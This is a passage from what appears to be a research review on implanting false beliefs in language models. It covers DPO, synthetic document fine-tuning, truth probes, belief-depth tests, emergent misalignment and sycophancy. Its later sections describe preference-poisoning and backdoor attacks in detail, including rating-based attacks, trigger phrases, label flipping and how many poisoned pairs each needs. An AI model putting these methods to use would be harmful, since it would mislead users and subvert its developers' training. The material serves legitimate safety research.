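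DPO still changed how Llama ranked ready-made answers, and it did so more than SFT. On pairs from a mixture of fields, the original model gave the harmful answer a higher probability, adjusted for length, in 24.8% of cases. This rose to 66.8% or 71.2% after DPO, depending on the training subject, and to 54.2% or 56.1% after SFT. Yet DPO did not make the model write such answers to the open-ended questions. That is possible because a harmful answer can become more likely than a sound one and still be unlikely.

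The absence of misaligned answers is weaker evidence for Qwen, because DPO raised its preference for harmful answers only from 22.5% to about 30%. Training also covered the 1,000 pairs only once. The longer training a developer would need to implant a persistent false belief might have a different result.

The open-ended questions could also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on harmful medical pairs might similarly behave well until a user mentions an illness.

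*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise from one set-up to another. Changing the format of the training data from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

### Harmless falsehoods

Most of this evidence comes from advice that could hurt somebody, so the model may change because the advice is harmful rather than because it is false. To separate the two, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used SFT with LoRA to train Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that had no harmful content. They sorted the answers by how wrong they were. In trivia, for example, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid counts as mildly wrong, and saying it floats in the Gulf of Mexico counts as very wrong.

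When the model was trained on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This rose to more than 60% when it was trained on the most incorrect mathematics. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Training on wrong answers barely reduced the model's general abilities.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. However, their grader excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. They also studied harmful advice, and subtly bad medical advice is not necessarily less harmful than obviously bad advice.

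Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed single facts about 12 recent events, which is closer to teaching a model that King was born in Boston. To generate the false answers, they either instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, or described a coherent world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model saw only questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers based on a coherent world caused less misalignment than the answers from a model instructed to assert the false outcome.

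The difference seems to depend on how strongly the model still represents the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate how far the true claim still outranked the false one after training. Among the models trained on instructed answers, this margin correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. All of these models stated the falsehood, but those that still represented the truth most strongly tended to behave worst. Twelve facts are a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the mismatch between what the models stated and what they represented caused the bad behaviour.

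If the same holds for DPO, a model that outputs "Boston" while still representing Portland as King's birthplace would be more dangerous than one whose internal representation had also fully changed to Boston. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only SFT, whereas DPO directly lowers the probability of the true answer. This could also weaken the model's internal representation of the truth, or it could leave that representation in place and only keep it out of the output.

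## Whether the model believes the false claim or only states it

After DPO on counterfactual pairs, a model might answer "Boston" because it now believes Stephen King was born there, or because it has learnt to give that answer while still believing he was born in Portland. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues built tests that help to tell these cases apart. They applied the tests to prompting, direct edits of a model's weights and training on generated documents, but not to DPO. No published study appears to have tested belief after DPO alone, so the evidence on DPO is indirect.

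### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. Their first test is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. Another language model judges whether each response fits the false claim or the truth better.

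The second test is whether the model keeps asserting the claim when challenged. Researchers tell the model that it has just been fine-tuned on a falsehood and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also ask it to find the error in a text that repeats the claim, and have another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third test examines the model's internal activations to see whether it represents the claim the way it represents true statements.

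They used 24 false claims in four groups, from the most plausible to the least:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
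- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The claim that King was born in Boston is most like the golfing claim, because it is conceivable but contradicts the training data. But King's real birthplace probably appears in that data far more often than the fact that the golfing claim contradicts, which would make it harder to displace.

### How a truth probe works

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that guesses from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on Llama 3.3 70B in these steps:

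1. Collect true and false statements about general knowledge. They made theirs from 200 multiple-choice questions.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer after the last token. For this model, that gives a list of 8,192 numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b for which σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
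4. Check that the probe also works on true and false statements from other datasets.
5. Apply it to the implanted claim and to the truth that the claim was meant to replace.

The claim passes only if the probe gets both wrong, rating the falsehood as true and the truth as false.

This probe is trained without any implanted claims, but a stricter version, the adversarial probe, includes them in its training data. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. If the probe still classifies an implanted false claim as true, the feature that separates true from false claims on the other subjects does not identify this one as false.

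### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues refined an earlier version of the method:

1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks up individual documents of each type and writes them. It then criticises and revises each one.
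3. A fixed marker goes in front of every document, and the loss ignores it. An equal number of ordinary web pages goes into the mixture. Without these measures, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, using the pre-training loss, so the model learns to predict every token of every document.

A standard run used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for one claim. Generating them cost about $80. Models typically began to favour the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregious claims required more.

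The documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with the original description. A source's reputation did not seem to affect the models, since attributing the claim to famous institutions rather than invented ones made no clear difference.

### Results for prompting, editing and SDF

Prompting and SDF both led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks and reasoning. AlphaEdit, an editing method that rewrites the weights linking a subject to a fact, mostly failed to do this. That may be partly because Slocum and colleagues implanted whole stories, which they had to split into short sentences for AlphaEdit. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit would implant a single fact, such as a person's birthplace.

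Only SDF produced claims that held up under pressure. Models given persuasive instructions often abandoned the claim, whereas SDF models defended it with details from their training documents. Reasoning for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, barely changed how often Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, stuck to its implanted claims, and it rarely reversed an early conclusion. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

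Prompting and SDF again both passed the standard probe for most claims. The adversarial probe caught most of these claims. The ones it missed were SDF claims about recent events: all those about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

SDF was least reliable on claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted how well SDF would work, explaining around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The formula for the DPO loss also makes a plausible falsehood easier to teach than an absurd one, so DPO may have the same limit.

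Other researchers have had less success with SDF. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which models trained with SDF reliably stated the claim when asked directly, but the claim often had no effect on related tasks. These experiments used about 4,600 documents per set of beliefs, far fewer than 40,000, which could explain the difference.

A model can also pass behavioural tests for a belief without that belief guiding what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the marking) as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model then endorsed this view in tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including debates. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on coding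 problems that it could pass by cheating. Learning to cheat usually makes a model misbehave more widely, and the new belief should have prevented that. Instead, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learnt to cheat without them.

Jose and Stastny found that SDF steered later learning when the documents created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, but failed when it had to override an existing one. They studied a value judgement rather than a fact, but a counterfactual pair also has to override something the model already holds.

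### The nearest test of DPO

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a method that includes DPO to train models to take on the characters of 15 historical figures, such as Charles Darwin. It tested whether the models came to believe what those people would have believed. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

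One of their methods, Open Character Training, starts with DPO and then uses SFT on the character's descriptions of itself. In the DPO stage, the chosen answers come from another model following a written description of the character, and the rejected answers are out-of-character replies from the model being trained. For comparison, they also trained models with SFT alone on 300 in-character answers.

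In one test, researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the model's side of a conversation, then told the model that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depends on the belief.

| Training | Defended the belief, Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoned from it, Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the belief, Qwen3 8B | Reasoned from it, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
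| SFT alone | 14.2% | 34.5% | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| DPO followed by SFT | 62.3% | 70.1% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

The Llama models trained with DPO and SFT defended only 13.5% of false claims that the character would have rejected, so they were not simply refusing to back down.

The probe scores also shifted, though less. On a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.201 more than scores for the other falsehoods in Llama, and by 0.089 more in Qwen. With a probe fitted to the original Llama model, the difference was only 0.04, but it rose to 0.39 after that probe was recalibrated. The direction of the change seems fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on how the probe is fitted and calibrated.

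This shows that a training sequence that includes DPO can produce more than recitation. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test the model between the two stages, so it is unclear whether DPO was responsible. They also trained whole characters, with an outlook that affects many answers, while a few hundred preference pairs about one man's birthplace contain no comparable outlook.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

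Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, argue that training on documents stores facts in a model, while DPO mostly changes which stored facts the model retrieves. Part of their case is mathematical. Because the aim behind DPO penalises divergence from the reference model, the best possible model can diverge only as far as its extra reward pays for:

KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δr / β

Here Δr is the gain in average reward. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that a model this close to its reference model has kept most of its earlier knowledge.

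The bound gives little reassurance for counterfactual pairs. With β at 0.1, a reward gain of 0.32 on a single question is enough for the probability of Boston to rise from 0.02 to 0.90 and that of Portland to fall from 0.90 to 0.09. The implied reward on such pairs can also keep growing as long as training continues. Yamamoto and Kawahara themselves consider training far past the optimum the real danger to stored knowledge.

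Another experiment used 8,819 facts that had changed over time. After training on documents covering the old and new versions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 88.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 73.8% after DPO with correct answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. In about 85% of the pairs, the rejected answer was also correct and differed only in style, so DPO was making the model less likely to state facts it had just learnt. A modified loss, which reversed those pairs to cancel out the effect of style, raised accuracy to 98.2%.

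DPO can evidently hide facts that a model has stored. This experiment can't show whether DPO can also store a new fact, because the documents had already supplied every fact. In counterfactual training, no document has taught the model that King was born in Boston, so DPO has no such fact to retrieve. Rozner and colleagues' results with KDPO show that a preference loss can still get a model to give the new answer reliably, at least under teacher forcing.

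Several earlier results suggest that such changes are shallow. After KDPO edits, models' answers did not reflect many of the edits' consequences, and RWKU's adversarial probes still drew out true answers after DPO. Singh and colleagues recovered more true information from models trained with several unlearning methods by rephrasing the questions. But a weakly trained model would also give some true answers, so these results don't prove that DPO leaves old beliefs intact when training is strong enough.

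### Whether the true fact remains in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether a model still holds facts it has stopped stating. They train the model to forget a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, so if it recovers the answers it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in the weights.

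Using mainly Llama 3 8B, they tested three methods:

- gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text
- RMU, which disturbs the model's activations when it processes the unwanted subject
- random incorrect answer, which is SFT on sentences that state wrong answers

Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Each time, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. For facts from pre-training, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing alone would have accounted for part of it. Deeb and Roger still conclude that the methods hid most of the information rather than removing it.

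They did not test DPO. Their closest method, random incorrect answer, trains on falsehoods but never directly lowers the probability of the truth, and it reduced accuracy less than the other two methods before any retraining. DPO does lower that probability directly, and Mekala and colleagues found that this was what made AltPO effective. DPO could therefore remove more of the old fact, but it could also teach the model a general habit of withholding certain answers, which a little retraining would undo.

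AltPO was tested on fictitious authors whom the model had learned about only in fine-tuning. Facts learned this way seem much easier to erase than facts from pre-training. When Deeb and Roger tried their test on invented birthdays fine-tuned into the model, retraining did not bring the forgotten ones back. AltPO might therefore hide a real author's birthplace without removing it from the model.

### Role-play and the limits of the tests

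A model could pass tests of belief by pretending. Training on counterfactual pairs might teach it something like "in this conversation, act as if King came from Boston", while it still believes he came from Portland. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by instructing a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but much worse when told to examine its own reasoning. SDF models kept asserting their claims under the same instruction, so they were probably not pretending in that simple way. However, a model that had learnt to keep pretending under scrutiny would get the same score as one that believed the claim.

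*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't assume a model believes a claim just because they fine-tuned the model on it. They have to check with the same imperfect methods they would use for any other claim.

One possible test is to see whether the model keeps stating the false claim when doing so could hurt someone. If a chat model is only pretending to believe that a cleaning product is safe to drink, it should stop pretending when a user is about to drink some, because its earlier training discourages dangerous advice. But the result could mislead either way. A model might warn the user out of caution whatever it believed, and some models give harmful answers even in scenarios they recognise as fiction.

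The challenge test can mislead if training has made a model defend whatever appears on its side of the conversation, whether or not it believes it. This may have happened with the models in which Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by SFT on bad medical advice. The Llama version defended 56% of the false statements attributed to it, and rates were high even for ordinary factual errors unrelated to the training. Comparing a claim with similar falsehoods, as they did for the historical characters, helps to rule this out.

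Truth probes may track whether a statement is plausible, coherent or likely to appear in a text, rather than whether the model believes it is true. Slocum and colleagues found that their adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The documents they generated contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which might have let the probe identify the false claims even if the model believed them. Conversely, claims from a prompt passed the standard probe even though the model gave them up in debate.

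Probe scores predict behaviour to some extent. In the characters trained with SFT, Sturgeon and colleagues found that models defended about 7% of statements with a truth-probe score one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it, but the correlation was only 0.21. They also trained a second probe to detect what a character would endorse. Its direction in the activations was almost unrelated to the truth probe's, so the truth probe was at least not just detecting which statements suited the character.

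A test becomes less informative once somebody trains a model to pass it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would believe any claim in a marked part of its instructions. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its own claim. With 10,000 claims in training, the model acted on new claims without mentioning their source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% for the original model. It still sometimes cited "the provided facts", which suggested that it was following an instruction. Reinforcement learning against such remarks raised the scores further. However, Sutradhar and Roger point out that this trained the model on their main measure of belief, so a high score might only mean that it had learnt not to mention its source.

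To get around this, they looked at which words the model's internal activations pointed towards as it answered, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When processing a false claim, the original model's activations pointed towards many of these words, and the trained model's towards few. Yet the trained model gave up its claims under repeated challenge more readily than ordinary SDF models did, so a lack of internal doubt by this measure does not guarantee that a model will stand by a claim.

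DPO on counterfactual pairs has the same problem more directly. If the pairs are about King's birthplace, asking the model where King was born tests exactly what it was trained on. Only other kinds of task can give much evidence of what it believes.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A deep false belief has to change the model's other beliefs. After SDF on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues count this as success. Some of the same changes might count as damage on a test of locality, and the consequences of a false claim can't easily be separated from collateral errors with any score.

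Some side effects are clearly unwanted. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without safeguards, the model mentioned the drug even when a user asked about careers in health policy. The marker and the web pages in the training mixture reduced these unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them.

SDF can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger measured this ability by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for fictional things from the average for real ones. After ordinary SDF on a single claim, models lost much of this ability, but their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

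Beliefs can also shift on subjects far from the training data. After Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model was trained with SFT on bad medical advice, the truth probe's rating of statements denying historical atrocities rose by 0.29, on the scale where 1 is the average true statement. Its rating of simple factual errors, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, rose by 0.01.

Only accuracy figures are available for DPO. Ye and colleagues showed that DPO on false biographies makes a model get many neighbouring facts wrong, but they did not show whether the wrong answers fit the false biography. If the model said that King's schools and childhood friends were in Massachusetts, it would have acquired a coherent set of false beliefs, whereas if it confused his novels with another writer's, it would just be less reliable.

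### Why short pairs may change less than documents

The table combines results from different models and kinds of claim, so it compares what researchers have shown for each method but doesn't rank the methods under equal conditions. The figures for direct answers and consequences are Rozner and colleagues' scores after 500 edits to Llama 2 7B. The figures for challenges are from the historical characters in Llama 3.3 70B.

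| Evidence | DPO | SFT on short answers | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the false answer when asked | 80.6, or 92.8 for KDPO | 93.5 | Yes, for most claims |
| Draws the consequences | 39.9, or 46.3 for KDPO | 44.4 | Yes, often over several steps |
| Stands by the claim when challenged | Untested alone; 62% when SFT followed | 14% | Yes, except for many egregious claims |
| Represents the claim as true | Untested alone; partly when SFT followed | Very little | Yes on standard probes; on adversarial probes only for the most plausible claims |

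SDF is a kind of SFT and uses the same loss on each token, so the difference between the last two columns must come from the training text and how much of it there is. The shallow results for DPO could have the same cause.

Variety in the training data seems to matter most. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. A single instruction produced only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions nearly the same way as models trained on more varied documents, but were much worse at using the claim elsewhere. A few hundred pairs that all ask where King was born are closer to the paraphrases than to the varied documents.

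The preference pairs also contain far less text. If each answer is about ten tokens long, 300 pairs contain 6,000 tokens of answers, whereas Slocum and colleagues usually needed one to five million tokens before a model favoured the false claim. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for the plausible claims, so the number of different texts matters less than this comparison implies.

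The prompts may matter as well. Slocum and colleagues tried SDF with generated conversations instead of documents. The conversations worked as well as documents if the model learnt to predict both sides, but less well if it learnt to predict only the assistant's replies. The DPO loss covers only the answers, so it does not teach the model what the prompts assume about King.

DPO also trains the model on the contrast between two answers. If both say that King was a novelist born in 1947, most of the training signal from those words cancels out, leaving mainly the swap of Boston for Portland. Training on an article about King's Boston childhood would instead use every sentence, including those about his school and his neighbours. The DPO loss can also fall simply because Portland becomes less likely, which doesn't require the model to connect Boston with its other knowledge.

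However, training on short texts can change how a model responds in other contexts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used SFT on brief replies to everyday events that all reflected a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. Across ten models, the trained belief appeared 14 to 24 percentage points more often in other kinds of response, such as how the model explained events or coped with them. On factual questions they were able to answer, models trained on the belief of being incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

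These were beliefs about the self, so the effect may not carry over to facts about King. But the replies were no longer than typical DPO answers. Unlike counterfactual pairs, they applied one belief to many situations without stating it outright. Preference pairs could do the same with a false birthplace if the chosen answers relied on it in a travel plan or a family history. Nobody appears to have tried this with DPO.

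## Errors, user feedback and poisoning in preference data

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately marked false answers as better to see what training would do. A developer who wants a truthful assistant can unknowingly train on the same kind of pair. Raters make mistakes, users of a chat service can approve false answers, and somebody with access to a dataset can tamper with it. Researchers call it preference poisoning when an attacker corrupts preference data so that the model acquires behaviour its developer did not intend.

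Honest mistakes in a preference dataset are usually scattered over thousands of subjects and often contradict each other, while an attacker can repeat one claim in every false pair.

### Honest errors in the labels

A preference label applies to a whole answer, so a biography of Stephen King that dates *Carrie* a year early could easily be preferred to a clumsier one with the right date. DPO would then make the wrong date more likely, along with everything else in the chosen biography, even though nobody preferred the error itself.

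Scoring truthfulness separately doesn't fully prevent less truthful answers from being preferred. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, rates each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method to turn these ratings into pairs, in which the answer with the highest overall score is chosen and another, picked at random, is rejected. An answer can therefore be chosen over a more truthful one if it scores well enough on the other three criteria.

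Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Sharma, Tong and colleagues that people, and models trained to predict their preferences, often prefer a well-written answer that flatters the user's view. If a user writes that King grew up in Boston and asks about his school there, an answer that accepts the premise may seem more helpful than one that corrects it.

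The preference data for OLMo 3 allows a rough check of how often this happens. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the user's position. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. When the premise was true, the figure was 87.3%. The labels mostly favour the truth, then, but about one in ten of these pairs rewards going along with a mistake. (The judge will have made some mistakes of its own.)

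A single wrong label about King's birthplace probably has little effect on the model. A misconception that most labellers share is more worrying, because DPO can greatly exaggerate a majority preference, as in the earlier calculation where 70% of labellers preferred Boston.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. DPO can increase it even when the training pairs contain no visible examples of it. Blank and colleagues measured one form, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, and 11 objections ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong.

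The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave way 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage left the rate about the same. Most of the rise came from the pairs mentioned earlier, which used Qwen3-32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. The other main group of pairs, for which GPT-4.1 had judged answers from 23 models, produced less than half the rise when used alone.

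The form of the DPO loss suggests why. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )

where the two probabilities are those that the two models assign to the answer y. DPO therefore rewards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behaviour that appears in none of the training pairs. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, presumably as a by-product of being better at following users' wishes in general.

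Blank and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. This cut the rate to 0.6%, compared with 35% for the original labels on the same pairs. Second, they trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way. SFT on the chosen answers alone had less than half the effect of DPO, while six other preference losses, including KTO, had at least as much effect as DPO.

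Hardly anything in the data looks suspicious. Only 4% of the pairs contain a multi-turn conversation, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs. A method based on the model's internal activations was used to find the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but removing them did not reduce it. The effect seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, since it took at least 75,000 randomly selected pairs to reproduce it in full.

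Yang and colleagues attribute much less of the sycophancy to preference training. They applied three tests of sycophancy to OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. DPO or a close variant raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, and these were only 2.2 to 4.0 points. On the test most like Blank and colleagues', OLMo 3 already gave way 60.5% of the time after SFT, compared with 63.8% after DPO.

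Differences between the tests may explain the two results. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user disputed answers to mathematics and medical questions at up to four levels of force, the last of which included citations. In Blank and colleagues' test, the user objected in one short message, on questions that all the models could answer correctly. DPO may have made OLMo 3 give way to mild pressure that it used to resist, without much changing its response to heavy pressure. In both papers, Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled, so the choice of teacher models seems to matter more than the use of DPO.

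A sycophantic model hasn't learnt any particular falsehood. It will change its answer from Portland to Boston for one user and to Chicago for the next. But sycophancy complicates one of the tests of belief. If a model gives up an implanted claim as soon as somebody argues with it, it may never have believed the claim, or preference training may have taught it to give up most claims when challenged. Testing whether it gives up true statements as easily would help to distinguish these explanations.

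### What users can teach a model by rating its answers

Some providers retrain their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who wants to plant a false claim this way can choose only the prompt and the rating, because the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still succeed. The simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced the false claim, then approved the answers that contained it and disapproved of the others.

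GPT-5 produced the requested falsehoods in 43% of attempts, and the two seven-billion-parameter models in the study did so at least as often. It is harder to get a model to repeat such a falsehood later, when a different user asks an ordinary question.

The main experiments used Zephyr 7B and KTO, which learns from single rated answers. Each run had 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. The claim was about an invented animal, and the correct answer was that no such species exists. For comparison, Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who could write training examples directly.

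| Attacker's access and training method | False claim chosen from two options | False claim in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | – |
| Direct access, KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Ratings only, KTO | 51% to 65% | Little or none; 16% with far more poison |
| Ratings only, DPO | 11% | 5% |

With direct access, the attack worked almost completely and barely changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, which fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. This is good evidence that preference training can teach a new claim as well as a new style, at least with KTO and a subject the model knew nothing about.

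The evidence for attacks through ratings alone is weaker. The 65% figure comes from conversations that included the question the attacker wanted to influence, and the 51% figure from conversations that did not. A model guessing at random between two options would score 50%, so the rise from 5% to 51%, though large, could mean that the model had lost confidence in the right answer without becoming convinced of the wrong one.

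When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the model went back to what it had said before training, with up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. The false claim appeared only with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. An attacker would be unlikely to control half of a real provider's feedback.

Two other targets, false financial news and insecure code, gave mixed results. After training, the model chose the false news, such as a sharp fall in the stock market, on 80.7% of the two-option questions, up from 34%. But like the invented animal, the false news did not carry over to open-ended answers in the smaller runs. Insecure code did carry over, and 60% of the programs the model wrote after training switched off a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model already knew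 how to write such code and only had to start preferring it. That fits Rafailov and colleagues' view that preference training selects among things a model can already do.

With DPO, the same poisoned data had far less effect than with KTO. The paper leaves it unclear whether the 11% reported for DPO is a rate or a rise over the untrained model. Either way, it is a small fraction of the KTO result, yet Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the loss. The DPO run shows at most that the poisoned data had some effect. Their broader claim is that ratings from ordinary users can change what a model knows. For factual claims, their evidence comes almost entirely from KTO and from questions with two options.

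None of these experiments tried to displace a well-established fact either. The model had no prior knowledge of the invented animal, and stock market news changes every day. A user who wanted the model to believe that King was born in Boston instead of Portland would have to overcome much more prior knowledge.

### Tampering with the dataset

An attacker who can edit a preference dataset has more options. Most research on such attacks has looked at backdoors, which make the model behave badly only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker adds the trigger to the prompts of some pairs and changes which answers are preferred in those pairs.

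Fu and colleagues' *PoisonBench*, first released in 2024, trained 22 models with DPO on data poisoned in this way. One kind of attack rewrote the chosen answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a company or a political subject. The trigger then increased the rate of such mentions in every model, with average rises over four targets ranging from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5 14B. Results varied just as much within a single model. In Llama 2 7B, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 96 points for Donald Trump but only 4 points for Tesla. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

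Mentioning Tesla isn't a falsehood, so these figures give little evidence about false beliefs. The other kind of attack is more relevant. Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback so that training rewarded the answer rated worse on one quality, which in some runs was truthfulness. They measured the damage with a reward model that scores answers for truthfulness in general. A lower score would mean a less truthful model, but it would not show that the attacker could choose what the model got wrong.

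In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues studied how few pairs an attacker would need to poison. They swapped the labels on some pairs in a dataset of 42,537 about harmful requests and added a trigger to the affected prompts. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, poisoning a random 4% of the pairs gave an average rating of 3.43. Poisoning a carefully selected 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, gave 3.42, while poisoning a random 0.5% gave 2.26.

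Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the pairs by training a model with DPO on the clean dataset and picking those it ranked most firmly in the right order. This fits the gradient described earlier, which gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks the wrong way round. The clean pairs teach the model to rank the selected ones correctly, so the selected pairs probably keep a large weight for longer after the attacker swaps their labels.

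An attacker would therefore need access to the dataset and to the model, or one very like it. The selected pairs differed greatly between models, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. The attack also required far more poisoned data without a trigger. Making Mistral harmful on all prompts took poisoning a carefully selected 25% of the data, which matched the effect of poisoning a random 50%.

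A false claim about King probably falls between these cases. It needs no special trigger, because King's name already limits it to a small set of prompts that the other pairs rarely cover. It should therefore take less poisoned data than making a model harmful in general. But the harmful answers in these datasets were ones a model might ordinarily give, whereas a false birthplace has to become more likely than an answer the model gives with great confidence.

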